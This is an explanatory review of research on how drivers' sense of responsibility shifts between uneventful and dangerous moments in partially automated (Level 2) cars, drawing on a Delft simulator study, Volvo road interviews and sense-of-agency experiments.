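# How drivers' sense of responsibility changes between quiet and safety-critical driving in partially automated cars

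## Partial driving automation and the kinds of responsibility involved

In partial driving automation, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout and stays responsible for the driving. Some drivers using it report feeling less responsible on quiet roads and more responsible when danger appears. The direct evidence is limited to a few written answers from one simulator study and some interviews. Judging this evidence requires first distinguishing at least three meanings of "responsible."

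In one example, a partially automated car has kept its lane on a straight, nearly empty country road for ten minutes at 50 km/h, while the driver has done little but look ahead. The car then comes up behind a motorcyclist riding at 40 km/h. The automation has not detected the rider, so the car doesn't slow down or sound a chime. It will hit the motorcycle unless the driver brakes or steers within the next few seconds.

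The ten minutes are low-demand driving, which requires little input and few decisions. The last few seconds are a safety-critical situation, in which a collision will soon follow unless the driver or the automation acts correctly. The drive is invented, but in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged a version involving sideways movement in a simulator at Delft. In their version, the automation steered into the path of a motorcyclist.

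### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

The levels of driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 2 system handles both steering and speed for long stretches. The driver watches the road, judges whether the car is responding properly to what is on it, and steps in when it isn't.

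SAE International defines these roles by how the system is designed, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver and is neglecting that role. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment. If the car in the example had braked for the motorcyclist at the last instant, the driver's role would have stayed the same.

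At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under limited conditions, and the person must be ready to take over when it fails or leaves those conditions. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state by itself. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, whereas the United Nations regulation for advanced Level 2 systems keeps the driver responsible. Under China's new mandatory standards, however, carmakers bear "some" legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

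Carmakers have been backing away from Level 3 partly because of that liability, and also because of high cost and weak demand. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models. Mercedes is meanwhile bringing hands-free highway driving to the United States in 2027, as DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Supervised automation will probably remain the kind most drivers encounter for some years.

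Three Level 2 systems on sale in late 2026 give a fair idea of what makers ask of drivers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives on city streets as well as highways. Version 15 began reaching American cars in November and still requires the driver to watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Elon Musk puts the number of paying customers at 1.7 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026). In its owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells owners to be ready to take over at any moment and adds, "You are driving Model S at all times."

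Ford's BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads the companies have approved. Ford's engineers explain in *Designed for Trust* (2026) that drivers must still pay full attention and be ready to resume control. GMC, a GM brand, also tells owners that their complete attention is always required. *Designed for Trust* reports 1.2 million vehicles equipped with BlueCruise, and GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) reports nearly 750,000 with Super Cruise. Both companies plan versions for 2028 that let drivers look away from the road.

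The makers' instructions all require the same supervision in minute four of the quiet stretch as in the seconds behind the motorcycle. Tesla asks drivers to take particular care at blind corners, at intersections and in narrow spaces, but it doesn't allow them to supervise less anywhere.

### Interventions, warnings and the time available

An intervention is any steering, braking or switching off by the driver that corrects or replaces the automation. It does not always turn the automation off. A BlueCruise driver can steer slightly to avoid a pothole and the system stays on, but tapping the brake returns control to the driver.

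The car sometimes signals that the driver should resume control, which is called a takeover request. Examples are Tesla's "Take over immediately" and Ford's "RESUME CONTROL", both of which come with a sound. Ford designed its warning to arrive before the system reaches its limits, for instance where the lane markings are worn, but this can only work for limits the system can detect.

A silent failure is an automation error that occurs without warning, so the driver must notice it. The undetected motorcyclist is the clearest example, since software can't warn about a rider it hasn't registered. Detection failures also happen outside simulators. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing a family of three. City News Service reports that the car had failed to detect the trailer and that the driver's hands had been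 off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes.

How long a driver has is usually given as time to collision: the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. If the driver in the example looks up when the car is 10 metres behind the motorcycle, the sum is

10 m ÷ (50 − 40 km/h) = 10 m ÷ 2.8 m/s ≈ 3.6 seconds.

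Slowing by 10 km/h takes only about half a second of hard braking, so the driver has almost all of the 3.6 seconds to notice the rider, realise that the car is not going to slow down, and get a foot onto the pedal. Whether that is enough time depends heavily on what the driver was doing just before.

### Felt, assigned and causal responsibility

Assigned responsibility is what the law, the manual or other people hold the driver to, regardless of the driver's state of mind. A crash in Fairfield, California, illustrates this. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that they had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators have not confirmed that the system was active at impact. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police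 cars* (2026), the California Highway Patrol's position was that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility for operating their vehicles.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a driver feels for the driving and its outcome, so a sleeping driver has none. Causal responsibility is the share of the outcome that the driver's own actions determined.

On the quiet road, the driver has full assigned responsibility but a small causal share, since the automation does nearly all of the steering and speed control. How responsible the driver feels is an empirical question. Once the motorcyclist appears, assigned, causal and felt responsibility may agree or differ. If the driver looks up with 3.6 seconds to go, feels that the rider's safety is now in their hands, brakes, and misses the motorcycle, all three agree. If the driver looks up with half a second to go, they may feel just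 as responsible and the police will hold them to the same duty, but they can do almost nothing to change what happens. If the driver never looks up and automatic emergency braking prevents the collision, the driver still had the assigned responsibility but did not affect the outcome, and may not even know there was anything to feel responsible for.

Looking away was also something the driver did, so it seems to belong in the causal account of the second case if that account starts a minute earlier. The driver's causal share depends on the period examined. A study that counts only the steering and braking during an emergency will give a lower figure than an inquiry that goes back to when the driver looked away from the road.

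Some direct evidence suggests that the responsibility drivers feel can differ from the responsibility they are assigned. For *Who's in charge?* (2020), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues had 20 people drive around San Francisco Bay in a modified Volvo that offered a Level 2 mode and what appeared to be a Level 4 mode, in which a hidden test driver in the back seat did the driving. They then interviewed the participants and compared subjective responsibility, which drivers feel, with objective responsibility, which manuals and the law assign. The two matched across both modes for only two of the 20 drivers. Most participants felt responsible in both modes, even though the system was supposed to be fully responsible at Level 4. The most common error was therefore to feel too much responsibility at Level 4, and these results are not evidence that Level 2 simply removes the feeling. The study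 compared modes, so it does not directly show how felt responsibility differs between quiet and dangerous moments.

Researchers often explain felt responsibility through the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an action and, through it, its effects. A driver has this sense when they press the brake and feel the car slow. Low agency may well weaken felt responsibility, but the two are distinct, because a driver can also feel responsible for other reasons. In the Volvo interviews, ten of the 20 participants mentioned simply being in the driver's seat as one thing that made them feel responsible at Level 4, when they were not causing the car's movements.

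### Matching responsibility to ability

A driver can be answerable for a car that somebody or something else is steering. In 2012, Flemisch and colleagues proposed a model that describes this situation in terms of ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability means having the skill, means and time to perceive a situation, choose a response and carry it out. Authority is what the person or the machine is allowed to do. Control is actually influencing where the vehicle goes. Responsibility includes both a duty assigned beforehand and accountability afterwards.

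The central rule, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt for AI systems in general, is an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to do, or have the authority to do more than they are able to. Flemisch and colleagues add that whoever exercises more control should have more responsibility.

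In the model, ability makes control possible and authority permits it, but a person with both may still do nothing. Responsibility, whether felt or assigned, may motivate them to act. The control they then exercise helps determine how accountable they are for the result. Flemisch and colleagues are describing accountability in this last step, while Novakazi and colleagues draw from the same model the psychological claim that drivers' perceived control influences how responsible they feel.

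These steps form a loop. A driver who controls little feels less responsible and so has less motive to take control, while one who has just grabbed the wheel feels more responsible and has more reason to keep hold of it. This loop would produce the reported pattern, but it is an inference from a conceptual model that was illustrated with prototypes of more highly automated cars and not tested on Level 2 drivers. The evidence that having control makes drivers feel more responsible is mixed. Drivers in the Volvo interviews connected the two. In tests of haptic shared control (driver and automation apply force to the steering wheel together) and traded control (they take turns steering), George and colleagues found no evidence that drivers felt more responsible in trials where they took over more often.

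Judged against the model, the design has a different fault in each half of the example. During the ten quiet minutes, the driver is able and free to drive but exercises almost no control while carrying all of the assigned responsibility. Flemisch and colleagues give nearly this case as their extreme example of inconsistency. Behind the motorcycle, the driver has too little ability. The driver is allowed to override the car at any moment, but that authority is of little use to someone who has half a second left or has lost track of the traffic.

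The designers' own prototypes also had this difficulty. In an emergency that left a human too little time to react, the automation could take over, but the driver kept the authority to override it because the law of the time required this. The designers knew this was inconsistent and accepted it.

### Meaningful human control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat the ordering rule as one part of a broader requirement called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might do harm for which no person could properly answer. For cars, it means that the system must respond to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour must be traceable to a responsible person, two conditions that Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven formulated in 2018.

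The first is tracking, which means that the behaviour of the whole system, people included, should vary with the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. People have an overwhelming reason not to run down a motorcyclist, and a car that keeps its speed as it closes in on one fails to track that reason unless the driver intervenes.

The second condition, tracing, is that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects should be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a recent restatement, includes designers and legislators among those whose will may lie behind a system's behaviour. In principle, a car could meet this condition through its engineers even if its driver felt no responsibility.

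Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found both conditions too abstract to build from and derived four properties that a designer could check:

1. The system has an explicit domain in which it may operate, one that covers what it ought to do as well as what it technically can, and it stays inside that domain. Whether a car that sometimes misses motorcyclists should be driving itself on country roads is a question of this sort.
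2. People and automation have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits. This breaks down if the driver assumes that the car has seen the rider.
3. People have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility. This is where the ordering rule comes in, and a car that alerts its driver only at the very last second would fall short.
4. The automation's actions link explicitly to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

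The fourth property concerns a driver's awareness of responsibility. It has a backward link, from an outcome to the human decisions that led to it, and a forward link, which says that anyone making a decision with moral implications should be aware at the time of being responsible for it. The forward link fits the case of the motorcyclist well, since the driver has to decide something and the stakes are obvious. It is harder to apply to the ten minutes before. Switching the system on was a decision, and perhaps so is each glance away from the road, but most of a quiet drive contains few moments that a driver would recognise as decisions. A driver can also be aware of being responsible without feeling it, and would readily agree to being responsible if asked, yet feel no responsibility while the road is empty. George and colleagues used a single rating as a proxy for this property, of how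 far drivers "felt responsible for the driving task", and relied on open questions at the end to find out which sense of "responsible" people had in mind.

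## What drivers report about responsibility in quiet and dangerous moments

The idea that drivers feel less responsible on quiet roads and more responsible in danger rests mainly on comments that three drivers wrote after a simulator experiment by George and colleagues in Delft. One felt more responsible when overtaking, another felt less responsible on a straight, monotonous stretch, and a third felt less responsible in light traffic. All 24 drivers also gave numerical ratings of how responsible they felt, but because of the experiment's design, those ratings could hardly have confirmed or refuted the pattern.

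### The Delft experiment

Between December 2023 and April 2024, George and colleagues recruited 13 men and 11 women, aged 23 to 36, from the students and researchers of Delft University of Technology. Each driver wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel that could push back against their hands. The simulated country road had two lanes, with straight and winding sections.

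The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h and the drivers had no pedals to use. All the other traffic moved at 40 km/h, with nine vehicles going the same way and five coming towards the driver. The car therefore had to move repeatedly into the opposite lane to overtake and return before the next oncoming vehicle reached it. A trial covered about 1.4 km and took around 103 seconds.

After four practice runs, each driver did nine trials. They steered the first one themselves. In the other eight, a simple automated system steered along a pre-recorded path, with four trials in each of two modes in random order:

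- In haptic shared control, the driver could correct the automation's steering continuously.
- In traded control, the automation let go as soon as the driver pushed harder than a small threshold (0.2 newton metres). Once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second, it gradually took the steering back.

In each of the eight automated trials, the pre-recorded path led into a motorcyclist. This simulated a silent failure in which the system had not detected the rider. A second motorcyclist posed no danger. The researchers varied the position of the dangerous one between trials so that drivers couldn't learn when to expect it. Drivers couldn't brake, so they could avoid the crash only by steering.

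The researchers had told the drivers that the automation was still in development and might misdetect objects and cause collisions. They had also said that drivers needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely and remained fully responsible for what the car did.

After each automated trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt responsible for the driving task when I was using the automated vehicle". After the last trial, they answered open questions in writing. Each topic had one question about positive experiences and one about negative ones, so for responsibility, drivers had to think of times when they felt responsible and times when they didn't.

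### What the drivers wrote

George and colleagues cite seven of the 24 drivers when discussing responsibility. Besides the remarks on overtaking, monotony and light traffic, most of these drivers' comments were about their role and the steering wheel. One driver felt responsible in both modes, as a supervisor in traded control and as the driver in haptic shared control. Another knew they were responsible even when they weren't actively steering. A third felt less responsible in traded control when they had disengaged from the wheel.

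A fourth driver felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a move, and also when they could have intervened but saw that the car would manage without them. The driver who mentioned light traffic also said they felt more responsible because they distrusted the system, having never driven one like it.

No single driver is cited as feeling both less responsible on a quiet road and more responsible in a dangerous moment, so that pattern is inferred from different people's answers. Each remark does imply some contrast, since somebody who feels more responsible while overtaking must feel less so at some other time. The questions also made contrasts more likely, because people who have to name a situation in which they didn't feel responsible will probably find one, even if the difference was slight.

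The word "quiet" also needs qualifying, because the monotonous stretches in this experiment were short. Drivers had nine vehicles to overtake in 103 seconds, or one about every 11 seconds on average, so these stretches can't have lasted anything like the ten uneventful minutes of a real country drive. If felt responsibility can dip within seconds on an empty bit of road, that would suggest a cause other than boredom or fatigue. But the drivers may also have been partly describing what they expected to feel on longer trips.

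George and colleagues classify the remark about overtaking under safety-critical situations, but it could just as well be about workload, because overtaking is also the part of the drive with the most to do. The driver had to judge a gap, watch the oncoming traffic and supervise the automation. The remark also concerns overtaking in general, and they don't report any driver saying that the motorcyclist in particular made them feel more responsible.

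The coding is also somewhat uncertain. Two researchers checked a list of 57 factors against the drivers' answers across all the topics, and at first agreed on 38 of them (67%). Their Cohen's kappa was −0.20, where zero means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is misleading here because the coders never both marked a factor as absent, and George and colleagues preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.54. The coders then settled their disagreements by discussion and ended up with 47 factors, including "monotonous driving" and "safety-critical situations". The published list doesn't show how many drivers' answers supported each factor, so the three drivers cited are a minimum.

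### What the ratings showed

Drivers rated their sense of responsibility highly in both modes, with no significant difference between them. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers about their responsibility beforehand was enough for them to internalise it. The instruction may have kept the ratings high, but so may having to intervene to avoid eight collisions, and every driver experienced both.

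The researchers predicted that drivers would feel more responsible in trials where they took over more often, and in trials where the car strayed further from the automation's path, since the driver had then done more to determine where the car went. Neither prediction held (p = 0.900 for takeovers, p = 0.769 for deviation from the path). The published slope for takeovers, 0.182, looks like a misprint, because the takeover slope for another rating is almost the same size but has p = 0.167. The relation isn't significant whichever figure is wrong.

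George and colleagues then looked for links they had not predicted, analysing each mode separately. They found three that involved felt responsibility:

- In haptic shared control, drivers felt more responsible in trials where they reacted later to the failure (slope 0.18, p = 0.04).
- In traded control, they felt more responsible in trials where their strongest push on the wheel was harder (slope 0.235, p = 0.04).
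- Also in traded control, they felt less responsible in trials where their force and the automation's opposed each other more (slope −0.27, p = 0.03).

The first two would fit the idea, which George and colleagues offer tentatively, that a late or forceful rescue makes a stronger impression on the driver than a small early correction. However, they did not correct for multiple tests. For felt responsibility alone, they tested nine behavioural measures in each of two modes, giving 18 slopes. About one of these would fall below p = 0.05 by chance if there were no real effects. Three did, but none of them would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 tests.

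George and colleagues report no link between felt responsibility and the smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist, one of the nine measures, which they calculated for every automated trial. This seems more relevant to the pattern than any of the links they did report. The smallest time to collision directly measures how close the call was, so if danger makes drivers feel responsible, the closest calls should have produced the highest ratings.

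That is only weak evidence against the pattern. All the trials contained the same kind of danger, so there was no safe automated trial to compare them with, and ratings that are already high have little room to rise. Each rating also covered a whole trial, so the ratings might not show the pattern even if it occurred in every driver. A driver whose felt responsibility was 5 on the straight and 9 beside the motorcycle might rate the trial 7, or 9 if they remembered the near miss best.

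### How the two steering modes differed

The modes did produce clear differences in behaviour. The researchers standardised each measure, so the differences below are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Traded control compared with haptic shared control | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction time to the silent failure | 1.33 longer | < 0.001 |
| Strongest steering force | 0.57 higher | < 0.001 |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
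| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer | < 0.001 |

Drivers in traded control reacted later, pushed harder and came closer to hitting the motorcyclist. Traded control made no significant difference to how much the forces on the wheel opposed each other, how often drivers reversed their steering, how jerky the car's path was or how far it strayed from the automation's route.

Part of the difference in takeovers and reaction time may come from how the researchers defined them. In haptic shared control, they counted a takeover each time the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, which can happen several times in a single correction because the automation keeps pushing. In traded control, one firm push disengaged the automation. The researchers also defined the start of the driver's reaction differently in each mode. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, but it showed the smallest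 difference of the four measures.

Drivers also rated haptic shared control higher for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory. If they hold up, drivers felt more in control in that mode without feeling noticeably more responsible, which doesn't fit well with the view that felt responsibility simply follows control.

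George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating such systems rather than as general facts about drivers. Their sample was small and young, and many participants had little experience of automated cars. The simulated automation was deliberately basic, with no warnings or takeover requests. Nobody in the simulator could get hurt, which matters more than usual in a study of how people respond to danger.

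### The Volvo drives of 2019

The other direct evidence comes from the Volvo drives on real roads around San Francisco Bay in June 2019, in which a hidden driver simulated the Level 4 mode. Gustav Erhardsson and Linnéa Lidander (2020) analysed the interviews that followed in a master's thesis also titled *Who's in charge?*, then wrote the journal article with Novakazi and one other co-author. The thesis reports 19 participants and the article 20, but both describe the same drives, so they count as one study.

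Each drive lasted about 90 minutes during rush hour, so that everyone drove in both congested and free-flowing traffic. Drivers could switch on the Level 2 mode whenever they liked. Before the drive, they had received spoken and written explanations of what each mode did and what they were responsible for in it. Afterwards, the interviewers asked whether they had felt responsible at all times, and when they had been responsible for the driving.

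Erhardsson and Lidander sorted the answers as follows. Not everyone commented on both modes.

| Mode | Driver responsible | Driver somewhat responsible | System responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 (17 drivers) | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 4 (18 drivers) | 10 | 3 | 5 |

About three quarters of the drivers felt responsible while using partial automation, and more than half still did when the car seemed to be driving itself. The later ratings from Delft, for a different kind of Level 2 system, are consistent with this.

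These figures compare modes rather than situations, because the interviewers asked about each mode as a whole. The Level 4 mode worked only in dense traffic, whereas drivers could use Level 2 on an open highway. The difference between 13 of 17 and 10 of 18 therefore mixes the effect of the automation with that of the traffic.

The thesis lists high speed among the reasons drivers gave for feeling responsible in Level 2. Mistakes do more harm at higher speeds, so this fits the idea that drivers feel more responsible when the stakes are higher. But driving fast on a nearly empty highway can demand little of the driver. If high speed keeps drivers feeling responsible, some quiet roads may not reduce that feeling at all.

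It's hard to know how much weight to give the remark, because speed does not appear in the table where Novakazi and colleagues counted drivers' reasons for their journal article. For Level 2, nine drivers said they were still monitoring or steering, three said they could switch the system on and off, two said they were in the driver's seat, and two mentioned the hold-the-wheel icon.

Drivers gave fewer reasons for feeling less responsible in Level 2. One mentioned that the car did the steering, accelerating and braking, and one said it performed too well to need any input. Novakazi and colleagues write that trust in the Level 2 system led participants to feel less responsible, a broader claim than those two mentions suggest.

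Erhardsson and Lidander go further in their checklist for designers, where they ask designers to consider that drivers feel more responsible at higher speeds and in denser traffic. The point about speed comes from the Volvo drives, but none of the drivers' reasons they list is about traffic density. The point about traffic seems to have been a reasonable guess at that stage, though it agrees with the Delft driver who felt less responsible in light traffic.

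### Ten experienced users

The participants in the Volvo drives were new to the system, but for the same thesis Erhardsson and Lidander also interviewed ten people who regularly used Level 2 automation in their own cars. They had planned tests on real roads, but because of the pandemic they held the interviews over Skype in 2020. Eight of the interviewees drove Volvos, one a Škoda and one a Nissan. They were not average drivers, because some worked at Volvo Cars and the rest came from a social media group for people with technical jobs or a strong interest in technology.

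The ten drivers rated how responsible they felt when driving themselves, when using their Level 2 system and when imagining a Level 4 system. They gave almost the same answer for the first two, feeling more or less fully responsible in both. Their reasons were also much the same, mainly that they were the driver and had control. They disagreed widely about Level 4.

They also used Level 2 selectively. Several said they switched it on only when they were comfortable with it, and those who thought the system had a lot of control linked this to good road conditions. Their high ratings therefore probably describe fairly easy driving, where the pattern would predict a drop. This is some evidence against a large drop, though the drivers were recalling months of trips from a desk, not reporting how a particular quiet stretch felt.

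Erhardsson and Lidander then gave the participants notes naming nine kinds of responsibility and asked them to arrange the notes by how strongly they felt each one with the system on. Supervising the system ranked above controlling the car. Among the broader motives, keeping people safe and being the driver ranked highest. Obeying the car's instructions ranked lower. Participants often treated the prompt to keep their hands on the wheel as advice they could ignore because, they said, they were the ones responsible for the driving. Drivers can evidently feel strongly responsible and still take their hands off the wheel.

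The interview guide asked whether the order of the notes would change in other situations. Drivers could have described a contrast between quiet and dangerous moments here, but the thesis reports no such answer. The closest related remark, in its discussion, is that there are "indications" that drivers feel less responsible once they know where the system works reliably, such as on part of a commute. A familiar commute is often uneventful, so this could be a drop in responsibility on quiet roads, or it could be an effect of trust that has little to do with how much is happening.

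One participant described nearly the opposite of feeling more responsible in danger. This driver trusted the system completely and said they would probably blame the car if they expected it to brake and it didn't, which would be a silent failure. The driver was only imagining the event, and blaming the car afterwards isn't the same as feeling no responsibility in the moment. Still, the answer shows that danger might raise or lower a driver's sense of responsibility, depending on what they were counting on the car to do.

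### Experiments that come close to varying danger

A direct test would put the same drivers through quiet and dangerous driving with the same automation and measure how responsible they felt in each. No published experiment appears to have done this. A few have come close, but they varied something other than the danger or measured something other than the drivers' sense of responsibility.

In *Adjustable automation and manoeuvre control in automated driving* (2019), Siebert, Radtke and colleagues had 42 students in Lüneburg, Germany, use a simulator in three ways: driving manually, watching a car drive itself, and using a joystick to tell an automated car to perform manoeuvres such as lane changes. The students went through city, country and highway situations in each condition and then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

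| Condition | "I was always in control of the situation" | "If an accident happens I am responsible" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual driving | 3.48 | 3.45 |
| Ordering manoeuvres | 2.50 | 3.14 |
| Full automation | 1.52 | 2.12 |

The students felt significantly less responsible under full automation than in either of the other conditions. When they ordered manoeuvres, they did not feel significantly less responsible than when they drove manually, even though they felt clearly less in control. Years later, the drivers in Delft similarly felt more in control in one steering mode but no more responsible.

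The students could not steer or brake in the automated condition, and Siebert and colleagues had told them only that the car would drive by itself, with no specific instructions about how safe it was. The low score for full automation can't be carried over to Level 2, where drivers can intervene at any time and are instructed to do so. The contrast with Delft raises the possibility that instructions matter a good deal, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show it. Each rating covered a whole block of up to 18 traffic situations, so the study did not measure whether the feeling changed from one situation to the next.

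In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about imaginary ambulances that needed nobody to steer or use the pedals. The staff answered questions about blame once for ordinary driving and once for emergency driving.

Emergency driving made participants significantly more anxious and less willing to ride, but it barely changed whom they held responsible for a crash. Thirty of the 34 named the same party in both cases, most often the crew on board, and 26 of those 30 assigned that party exactly the same share of responsibility. Among the 18 who named the crew both times, the crew's average share went from 8.44 to 8.56 out of 10.

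This is the only one of these studies in which the same people answered questions about both calmer and more urgent driving, and their answers about responsibility hardly differed. But they were judging who ought to answer for a crash, which is closer to assigned responsibility than to what a driver feels at the wheel. Both questions were also about a crash that had already happened, so the "calm" condition wasn't free of danger. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that the answers may reflect professional roles, and a crew member's role is the same whether or not the siren is on. A duty that people attach to a role may well change less between situations than a driver's feeling of responsibility, which depends on what is happening on the road.

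Two simulator studies deal with danger and the sense of agency, but neither tests how danger affects drivers' feelings. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021) had another vehicle cut in front of participants and suddenly slow down. The car sometimes helped them brake without their knowledge. All participants faced the dangerous cut-in, so the experiment varied the help rather than the danger. The automation was also only a braking aid, far short of Level 2. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) studied how handovers between driver and car affected 33 participants' sense of agency and perception of danger. It therefore treated perceived danger as a possible effect of the handovers.

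### How strong the direct evidence is

The pattern is really several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Direct evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some drivers feel less responsible in quiet driving | Two written answers reported by George and colleagues; a hint about commutes in the thesis by Erhardsson and Lidander | Weak, but enough to show that drivers report it |
| Some drivers feel more responsible in danger | One written answer about overtaking; high speed as a reason in the Volvo drives | Weaker, because neither isolates danger |
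| The same driver swings from one to the other | Implied by single remarks | Not measured |
| Danger causes the rise, and not the extra work that comes with it | None | Not tested |
| The change is common, or large | None | Unknown |

When researchers ask about Level 2 driving as a whole, most drivers say they are responsible. The Delft ratings, the Volvo drives and the ten interviews all support this, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence that felt responsibility falls on quiet roads. If it does fall there, it may dip from a high level, or fall only in some drivers.

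These questions may partly measure whether people know the rule. The Delft and Volvo drivers had all heard beforehand what they were responsible for, and the ten experienced users had owned their cars long enough to know. A driver who has felt nothing in particular for ten minutes can still truthfully agree that they are responsible for the car. If many drivers answered this way, the high ratings they gave after the trip would hide the drop in felt responsibility that the written remarks describe.

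## Why having little to do weakens the sense of responsibility

A driver could feel less responsible on a quiet road for two reasons. While the automation steers and controls the speed, the driver may lose their sense of agency because they no longer cause what the car does. They may also notice that the car would have managed just as well without them. Researchers have tested both ideas in experiments, but mostly on people who were watching aircraft on a screen, steering a cursor or sorting rectangles, and very little of this work involved cars.

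### Intention, action and effect

A driver who overtakes a van by hand intends to get past it, turns the wheel and sees the car move out. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian describe how the sense of agency develops from intention to action to effect. Some of it comes before the movement, from choosing and preparing the action. The rest comes afterwards, if the result is what the person expected.

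Experiments suggest that choosing in itself strengthens people's sense of agency. People felt the most agency when they had many options and the least when they had only one. In another experiment, people felt less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and the people giving the orders also felt less than when they acted themselves. A driver who switches on a Level 2 system is a bit like the person giving orders, though handing a task to a machine may feel quite different from coercing somebody.

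On a quiet stretch, the automation takes over the steering and most of the small choices. The driver still intends to stay in the lane and get home, and the car normally does what they intend. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, suggest that this match between the car's movement and the driver's intention may be critical to the sense of agency when driver and car share control. If so, a car that keeps its lane perfectly should leave an idle driver with some sense of agency.

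The match no longer holds when the car heads for a motorcyclist. By this account, drivers' sense of agency should be lowest just after the automation fails without warning, and should recover only once they take over. So if agency explains why drivers feel more responsible in danger, the cause must be their own intervention, because danger alone would make them feel less responsible.

### How researchers measure agency

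The simplest method is to ask people how much control they felt. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, distinguish the feeling of agency, which is immediate, from the judgement of agency, which is a considered view about who did something. A rating given after a drive mainly captures the judgement. Wen and colleagues add that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to score each one differently, even if their experience was the same throughout.

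Intentional binding measures the sense of control indirectly, without asking people about it. In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. They press a key whenever they like and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later. On some trials they report where the hand was when they pressed the key, and on others where it was when they heard the tone. They typically place the key press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the gap between them seems shorter than it was. *The psychology of volition* reports that when researchers triggered the movement with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the movement and the tone instead seemed further apart than they were.

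That reversal is a good reason to think that binding has something to do with agency, but researchers disagree about how much. Moore and Obhi (2012) reviewed the early studies and found the link compelling but not yet fully explained. Since then, the evidence has remained mixed. Wen and colleagues cite experiments in which binding and ratings agree and others in which they differ. They suggest that binding may reflect how causal relations affect our perception of time, whereas ratings also reflect expectations and inferences. In one experiment that Limerick and colleagues discuss, participants who had learned that a tone would very probably follow their action showed binding even on trials without a tone.

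Binding is also hard to use in a car because it requires a separate action, a noticeable delay before the effect and many repetitions. Steering is continuous, and a delay between turning the wheel and the car's response would make the car harder to drive. Wen and colleagues propose observing the driver's behaviour instead. For example, a researcher could introduce a small disturbance and see whether the driver corrects it, on the theory that only a driver who still feels in control would do so.

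### Agency as automation increases

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested the effect of automation with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft on a navigation display. On every trial, another aircraft appeared in its path, marked with a red circle. The participant or the automation then had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to activate it.

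| Condition | Choosing the heading | Entering it | Pressing the button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message showing whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect. Participants estimated this delay after each trial. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

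With each step towards full automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and felt less like the cause. Both effects were large (partial eta squared, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings). Within individuals, longer time estimates went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, though each person's correlation was based on only four data points.

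The first three conditions are the most useful to compare when thinking about drivers. In all three, participants pressed the same button and saw the same kind of message after the same delays, but their sense of agency fell as the computer took over the steps before the button press. Approving a machine's plan evidently feels less like one's own action than making the plan does.

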